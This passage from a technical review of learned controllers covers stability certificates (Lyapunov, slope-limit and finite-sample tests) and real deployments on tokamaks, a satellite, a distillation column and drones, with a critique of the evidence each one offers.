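where ψ(w) measures the disturbance's effect. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, a state that starts with V at or below ρ stays there, provided that the next state is always in the box. For the doubling plant with u = −1.5x, the bound on V = x² from the second section has this form, with κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w². If |w| is at most 0.1, the smallest suitable ρ is 0.04, so an error that starts within 0.2 stays within 0.2. This is the best possible bound, because a constant push of 0.1 makes the error settle at 0.2.

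Convergence to the target is still possible if the disturbance fades with the error. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) considers disturbances whose maximum size depends on the state, and uses networks with a limit on how steeply their output can change. Limiting the steepness of V doesn't rule out any Lyapunov function that a proof might need, because V can be multiplied by a small positive constant to make it less steep without affecting the proof.

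Verification can also treat an uncertain plant parameter, such as mass or friction, as an extra input. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) searches for counterexamples over states and parameters together to find a region of attraction that holds for the whole parameter range. Its policy also depends on the parameters, so the controller has to know their current values. Each uncertain parameter adds a dimension to the search.

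For moving references, a verifier can check contraction. Li and colleagues' tutorial does this by comparing each state x with a nearby state x + δ, inside a region that the verifier has already shown trajectories can't leave. The search covers both x and δ, so a six-state plant requires searching 12 dimensions. The vehicle in the table doesn't need this larger search because its path is a fixed circle and its speed is constant, so the distance and heading errors follow fixed equations.

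### Bounds on the policy's slopes

A certificate can also cover a whole family of policies without using their individual weights. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, use only upper and lower limits on each of the policy's slopes, the rates at which each output changes with each measurement. The plant must already be stable, with an existing controller if necessary, and the learned policy adds to that controller's input.

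The previous section used such limits to build a family of stable policies for the doubling plant. To apply them here, let −1.5x be the existing controller, v the learned policy's output and e a random exploratory input:

x' = 0.5x + v + e

If v is zero at the target and its slope stays between −1.4 and 0.4, the combined slope stays within the earlier limits of −2.9 and −1.1, and |x'| is at most 0.9|x| + |e|. A limit on only the magnitude of v's slope would have to be 0.4, which would exclude most of these policies.

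Jin and Lavaei's test extends this to many states and inputs in continuous time:

1. Write each output of the policy as a sum of parts, one for each measurement. The slope limits keep each part between two fixed multiples of its measurement.
2. Express each of these limits as a quadratic expression that can't be negative.
3. Search for a function V = xᵀPx that is never negative, together with non-negative weights for the expressions in step 2, such that V rises no faster than γ|e|² − |x|²/γ for every policy within the limits.
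4. Integrate this inequality over time. For a plant that starts at the target, the total squared state is then at most γ² times the total squared exploratory input.

Here γ is a bound on the loop's amplification (its L₂ gain), not the discount factor. For a fixed γ, step 3 is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard software solves efficiently. The designer starts with a small γ and raises it until the program has a solution. Similar quadratic limits describe the nonlinear parts of the plant.

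The test becomes less strict as the designer supplies more detail about the policies. Jin and Lavaei compared three levels of detail on simulations of four aircraft in formation and of a power grid with 39 connection points:

| Known about the policy | Largest certified slope, aircraft | Largest certified slope, grid |
|---|---|---|
| Overall limit on its response | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each controller uses | 1.2 | 0.6 |
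| Also the sign of most slopes | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The aircraft model has 15 state variables, far more than the planar quadrotor's six, and the test needs no division into boxes. The learned policies also outperformed the existing controllers, reducing the cost from 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. A grid policy trained without slope limits did slightly better at first, but its performance began to fall after about 500 updates, and it eventually destabilised the grid.

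The largest limits in the table rely on weaker evidence than the others. Jin and Lavaei rescaled the network's weights to enforce the overall limit, but inferred the signs of the slopes from observations during training. A slope could have the opposite sign at a state that training never visited. The limits on the nonlinear parts also hold only for angles up to 90° for the aircraft and angle differences up to 60° for the grid. The test assumes, but doesn't prove, that the state stays within these ranges.

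### Confidence from a finite number of runs

When no model is available, a certificate has to come from data. In their 2026 paper, Han and colleagues propose a test that uses M independent runs of T steps each. They cap the squared error at c̄ and call the result c(x). The candidate L must lie between α₁c(x) and α₂c(x), with both constants positive. At each recorded step, the test calculates

D = L(x') − L(x) + α₃c(x)

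The theorem requires the average of D over all runs and steps to be at most −ε. It also makes three assumptions about the closed loop:

- The distribution of states settles to a unique long-run distribution.
- Runs can start from every state within some distance of the target.
- The distribution settles fast enough. Its distances from the long-run distribution, added up over T steps, never exceed 2T^η, for some constant η between 0 and 1.

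The paper writes γ for η. Under these conditions, the theorem gives a probability of mean-square stability of at least

1 − exp(−2Mβ²/((2α₂ + α₃)²c̄²)), where β = ε − 2(α₂ + α₃)c̄T^(η−1)

The term subtracted from ε accounts for the finite length of the runs, and the exponential accounts for their finite number. The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to be from its true mean. With M = 1,000, β = 0.1, α₂ = 1, α₃ = 0.1 and c̄ = 1, the exponent is −20/4.41, so the chance that the sample average is too low by 0.1 or more is at most about 1.1%. With 100 runs, the limit is 64%.

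The conditions in the rest of the theorem can't all hold. Summing D along a run cancels the intermediate values of L, leaving the last value minus the first, plus the α₃c terms. L is always between 0 and α₂c̄, so the average of D is at least −α₂c̄/T. With the numbers above, ε can therefore be at most 1/T. But the correction for finite length is at least 2.2/T, so β is negative for every T. Because the formula squares β, it can still return a probability close to 1, but that number is meaningless.

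The paper's experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. It used 20 runs of 250 steps to train a policy for a pole on a cart. With the experiment's other settings, the theorem would require runs of at least 150,000 steps. The plotted simulations are evidence that the policy is stable, but they don't prove it. In them, the policy stabilised the pole and the cart, while the standard algorithm REINFORCE left the pole oscillating and the cart off target.

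Even a corrected theorem would need data not used in training. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a policy, a function L and constants chosen before the runs, but Han and colleagues' algorithm updates the policy and L from its runs and stops when some α₃ satisfies the condition. This gives it many chances to satisfy the condition by luck. If 100 unsuitable candidates each had an independent 1.1% chance of passing, at least one would pass about two-thirds of the time.

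Testing 100 candidates fixed in advance would take about 2,000 runs instead of 1,000 to keep the total risk near 1.1%. Training a network searches through infinitely many candidates, so it is simpler to freeze the policy, L and the constants, then collect new runs and apply the test once.

New runs can still support a more modest claim about the error at a single step T. If the squared error is capped at 1, its average over 1,000 runs at that step, plus 0.048, is an upper limit on its expected value with 99% confidence. This holds for any policy and plant as long as the runs are independent and start as they would in use, but it doesn't cover later steps.

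### What each certificate covers

The methods differ in what they need to know and in what they guarantee:

| Method | Plant | Starting states | Disturbances | Time span | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified Lyapunov function | known model | all with V below ρ | only those in the check | unlimited | decay rate and final error |
| Generalized function tested on samples (Long and colleagues) | simulator | random sample | none | M steps from each sample | none |
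| Slope limits (Jin and Lavaei) | stable linear part, limits on the rest | at the target | any with finite total energy | unlimited, within assumed ranges | limit on amplification |
| Finite-sample test (Han and colleagues) | no equations, but assumptions about its long-run behaviour | all within some distance | random effects in the runs | unlimited in the claim, but the proof fails | mean-square convergence |

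A verified Lyapunov function gives the most information about performance, though its bounds can be loose. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, it guarantees that the error falls below 2% of its initial value within 75 steps, while the clipped loop takes only eight steps from 0.95. A Lyapunov function also limits overshoot. For the loop with a and b, the function a² + 8b² starts at 8 when a = 0 and b = 1 and cannot increase, so a can never exceed 2.83, compared with its actual peak of 2.

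Other requirements need separate checks. Bound propagation can check peak control effort by finding an upper limit on the control input over the certified region. To check a gain margin, the designer can treat the actuator's strength as an extra variable that ranges over the required values. Tolerance to delay takes more computation to verify because the state must include past measurements or inputs, each of which adds dimensions.

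## What learned controllers on real machines show

Learned controllers have held fusion plasmas in position, turned a satellite in orbit and run a distillation column for months. Their developers reported no stability proofs. They relied instead on simulation, hard limits, conventional controllers and, for the distillation column, human operators.

### Plasma control on TCV

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that confines a hot plasma with magnetic fields. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its confinement but makes its vertical position unstable, so a controller has to keep adjusting the voltages of the magnetic coils. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to do this on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy read 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages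 of 19 coils 10,000 times per second. It had to follow changing targets for the plasma's current, position and shape.

The researchers trained the network entirely in a simulator. They varied the plasma's pressure, resistivity and current profile between episodes and included the real machine's delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets. An episode ended with a large penalty if the plasma broke an operating limit or entered a regime that the simulator modelled badly. Before each experiment, automated tests confirmed that the network computed its output within 50 microseconds. On the machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a fixed time.

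In the first demonstration, the researchers aimed to keep the current within 5 kA of its target and the shape within 2 cm. The policy's root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm. In a harder test, it stabilised a plasma whose vertical error would otherwise have doubled every half a millisecond (a growth rate of 1,400 per second). Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably do this too, but only after much more design work. Their main argument for the method is that it saves this work. They measured its accuracy against the targets instead of against a conventional controller.

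They trained with γ = 0.99, which gives a look-ahead of only 10 milliseconds at this control rate. The plant's fast divergence helps here, because the vertical error in the harder test would grow by about 15% per step, well above the roughly 1% above which a one-state plant's discounted optimum is always stable at this γ. A plasma has many more states, so the calculation only makes it plausible that discounting did no harm.

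When the reward specified only the plasma's current and position, one policy made the plasma rounder, which removes the vertical instability.

Some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation, settled off target. Degrave and colleagues left these errors and an analysis of the loop's robustness to future work.

### More accurate in simulation, worse on the machine

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* set out to make these policies more accurate. One change was a sharper reward, which gave full marks only for zero error where the old one had tolerated small errors. The researchers tested it by holding a plasma's current and shape constant on TCV for one second:

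| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Improved training, old reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Improved training, sharper reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The sharper reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, so chance may explain part of the difference. The researchers suspect that the real plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the range used in training.

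A second experiment shows more clearly that a controller can be accurate without being stable. The policy had to bring together two points at which the magnetic field has no radial or vertical component, a configuration called a snowflake. With a reward that emphasised these points, the error in their position was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in an earlier discharge. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically, and the policy lost control of it 0.58 seconds after the handover. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before the loss, and the discharge would have passed a half-second test.

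The researchers also gave the policy the average error in the plasma current since the start of the run. In simulation, this greatly reduced the steady offset. Using the average is weaker than integral action, because the average can stop changing while the error is still non-zero.

Policies also lost accuracy away from their training targets. In simulation, moving the target shape down by 2 cm raised the shape error from 0.67 to 0.78 cm. Moving it by 10 cm raised the error to 3.4 cm, and at 20 cm the policy failed to form the required shape.

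### PID, LQR and reinforcement learning on EXL-50U

EXL-50U is a compact tokamak in China. In one series of 251 discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, which is a sudden loss of the plasma. Loss of vertical control caused about three-quarters of these disruptions. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, published in August 2026, compares three kinds of controller for this task.

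The learned policy received only the vertical position and set one coil voltage. Its reward at each step was the reduction in distance from the target, with no penalty for control effort. A policy that receives only position can't stabilise an undamped mechanical system, but here electrical resistance provides damping. The paper's simplified model has one unstable and one stable mode, and position feedback alone can stabilise it if the stable mode decays faster than the unstable one grows.

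The researchers designed or trained the controllers on a simulation of one discharge and tested them on a simulation of another. The reference rose by 5 cm, held and returned within a quarter of a second. All controllers faced the same noise, measurement delay and voltage limit. The error index in the table multiplies the absolute error by the elapsed time and adds up the result, so late errors count most:

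| Controller | Settling time | Error index (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Root-mean-square voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | did not settle | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| Learned policy | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Learned policy with integral term | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The plain learned policy had more than twice PID's error but used about a third less voltage. Adding an integral term cut LQR's error to a tenth of its earlier value, so plain LQR was a weak baseline. With the same addition, the learned policy had the lowest error of all the controllers, less than half of PID's and a third of LQR's with integral action.

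The settling times overstate how well the plain learned policy performed. Settling time here is the first moment, from 10 ms onwards, at which the error stays within 5 mm for 20 ms, regardless of what happens later. The policy therefore got the best possible score even though its later errors were larger than PID's.

The researchers then ran the policy with the integral term on simulations of four discharges, including the one used for training. The policy followed the same reference each time without retuning, with an error index between 2.0 and 3.1. These results cover only the four reconstructed plants and give no bound for plants between or beyond them.

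They also used reinforcement learning on the machine itself. In more than ten discharges, a learned policy took over from the usual PID controller for a fixed period and kept the plasma's vertical position stable. For seven of these, the researchers compared the last 0.1 seconds under PID with the first 0.1 seconds under the learned policy. The mean absolute error was typically 1 to 5 mm for both, and the learned policy used less voltage in all seven.

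PID always ran first in this comparison, so the learned policy took over a plasma that PID was already controlling. The comparison also ends just before a harder phase. In the discharge that the paper shows in detail, the plasma current began to fall 0.1 seconds after the policy took over. The vertical position then drifted from its target and the oscillation grew while the policy was still running. The results support the claim that the policy can achieve similar accuracy to PID with less control effort on a steady plasma, but it did not perform as well when the plasma changed.

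### A satellite in orbit

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first successful in-orbit test of an attitude controller trained by reinforcement learning. The test took place on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that turns by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. Once per second, the controller set the torque on each wheel to bring the satellite to a fixed orientation and hold it there.

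The researchers trained the policy in simulation, adding sensor noise and varying the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%. The real wheels behaved worse than the simulated ones. Some did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and the measured speeds sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute.

Even so, in two series of seven and six turns, the policy always brought the error on every axis below 1° for at least 15 seconds. Turns in the first series took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. The policy kept its final accuracy in orbit but settled more slowly. Under a 40-second settling limit, it would have passed every simulated turn in that series and failed every real one. The errors were measured with the satellite's own gyroscopes, so they don't include any drift in those sensors.

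InnoCube's standard controller, which reacts to the error and the rate of rotation, reached the 1° band in only three of the seven turns and two of the six. The comparison favours the learned policy, whose reward specified an accuracy of about 1°. The engineers had not tuned the standard controller for precision because the satellite's main mission never needed accuracy better than 17°. Djebko and colleagues present the comparison as context and say that the standard controller moved more smoothly.

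To protect the satellite, they limited the speed and torque of the wheels and ended each experiment after 15 minutes. A separate program would switch the learned controller off if, for example, the satellite turned faster than 20° per second. InnoCube can tumble safely because the solar panels on its long sides still supply enough power. No experiment triggered the shutdown.

The limit on wheel speed gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. Suppose that the satellite and its wheels start at rest and no outside torque acts on them. Their total angular momentum then stays at zero, so about each axis

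satellite's rotation rate = wheel inertia × wheel speed / satellite's inertia

in size. With the limits used in orbit, 1,500 revolutions per minute for two wheels and 700 for the third, this comes to about 12° per second around two axes and 24° around the long axis. The monitor is still necessary because 24° exceeds the permitted 20°. This argument proves only that the rotation is bounded, but it needs just a few measured numbers and no analysis of the neural network.

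Other groups have tested their controllers only on the ground. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control (2025)* reports 10,000 simulated runs for each of nine controllers, followed by tests of policies on representative flight hardware connected to a real-time simulator. Djebko and colleagues call for formal verification in addition to the limits and monitoring they used.

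### A distillation column with operators standing by

The Japanese industrial control systems maker Yokogawa (2022) reported that a learned policy had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without a break. The column separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The policy sets two valves to hold the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. The company said operators had set these valves by hand because neither PID nor advanced process control, which uses a model to predict the plant's response, could automate the job.

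Engineers trained the policy on a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then checked its commands against past operating data, including periods with problems, and against live data. Experienced operators judged whether the commands made sense. *Yokogawa's "A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators entered the policy's valve settings into the control system by hand before it got direct control.

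The plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown systems, and operators could stop the policy and return to normal control. The operators had run these valves by hand for years, so they knew how to take over. Several times during the 35 days, the policy moved the valves in ways they had not expected, and they phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it.

After nearly a year of tests, the plant's owner formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The system keeps the level within 5% of the target, and the staff hope to reach 2%.

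These figures come from the company that sells the system, and they compare it with manual control, so they don't show how it compares with a well-tuned automatic controller. It is also unclear whether a single fixed policy was used for the whole of the long run. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after maintenance changed the plant, while Yokogawa's later account describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns.

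### Fair comparisons for drones

Unequal tuning, as on InnoCube, is common in drone research. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies that compared learned policies with geometric control, a standard method with one feedback loop for position and another for orientation. In all four of the learning-focused studies, researchers had optimised the learned policy, but not the conventional controller, for the task's objective. In one of the four, the learned policy also made better use of information about the path ahead.

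Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences in a simulation of a quadrotor with a fixed arm. The tip of the arm had to hover at a point or follow a curved path. They trained a policy with PPO and used an automatic search to tune the geometric controller's eight gains. Both methods had the same objective, tasks and information about the path.

Most of the learned policy's advantage then disappeared. The geometric controller had the smaller steady-state error, and the learned policy recovered better from an initial disturbance. As a result, geometric control did better on slower tasks and the learned policy on more agile ones. An engineer who mainly needs accurate hovering would therefore have little reason to choose the learned policy on performance alone.

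None of these experiments on plasmas, satellites, chemical plants or drones includes a measured comparison with model predictive control, which uses a model to replan a short sequence of inputs at every step. Kunapuli and colleagues mention a growing consensus that learned policies need less computation for agile flight, but they tested only geometric control and reinforcement learning.

### What protected the machines

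The safeguards suited the plants, and several would not work elsewhere:

| Machine | Time under the learned policy | Protection if the policy failed |
|---|---|---|
| TCV | up to about 1 second | short experiment; training had penalised unsafe states |
| EXL-50U | 0.2 seconds in the discharge shown | short, fixed takeover period |
| InnoCube | up to 15 minutes per experiment | automatic switch-off, then safe tumbling |
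| Distillation column | 35 days without a break | interlocks, emergency shutdown and operators |

People could take over from the controller during the longest run, but on TCV an error doubles every half a millisecond, too fast for anyone to intervene. Switching to a conventional controller helps only if the plasma is still inside that controller's region of attraction. Input limits bound the satellite's motion, but on an unstable plasma they reduce the range of errors from which any controller can recover.

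A conventional inner control loop can make learning easier as well as safer. On Schenke and Bukarov's real pendulum, the policy chose only the cart's speed, and a pre-tuned controller drove the motor to reach that speed. A separate safeguarding algorithm prevented harmful commands during training.

Some experiments on real robots have come with a stability theorem. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* reports tests of its method on a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot. But its theorem covers only an exactly optimal policy, not the trained networks.

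These successes show that a learned controller can work on a real machine without a stability proof, but they provide much less evidence about how often such controllers fail. Ten discharges without a loss of control, for instance, would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 26%, even if all the discharges were alike. The 13 turns in the satellite's two main series give a bound of about 21%. Those bounds may be acceptable for a short experiment or a satellite that can tumble safely, but they would be far too high for an aircraft like the X-29 or a tokamak in which one loss of vertical control could damage the structure.

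A proof would also have had to cover the conditions the controller met on the machine. A proof for a steady plasma on EXL-50U would not have applied once the current began to fall, and a proof for the simulated snowflake on TCV might have left out whatever made the real plasma oscillate. Part of this work looks feasible for EXL-50U. The full plasma model has 386 states, far too many for verification methods that divide the state space into boxes, but the researchers also derived a two-state model. Engineers could try to certify the policy on the smaller model for a range of growth rates and delays, then check whether measured discharges stay within those ranges.
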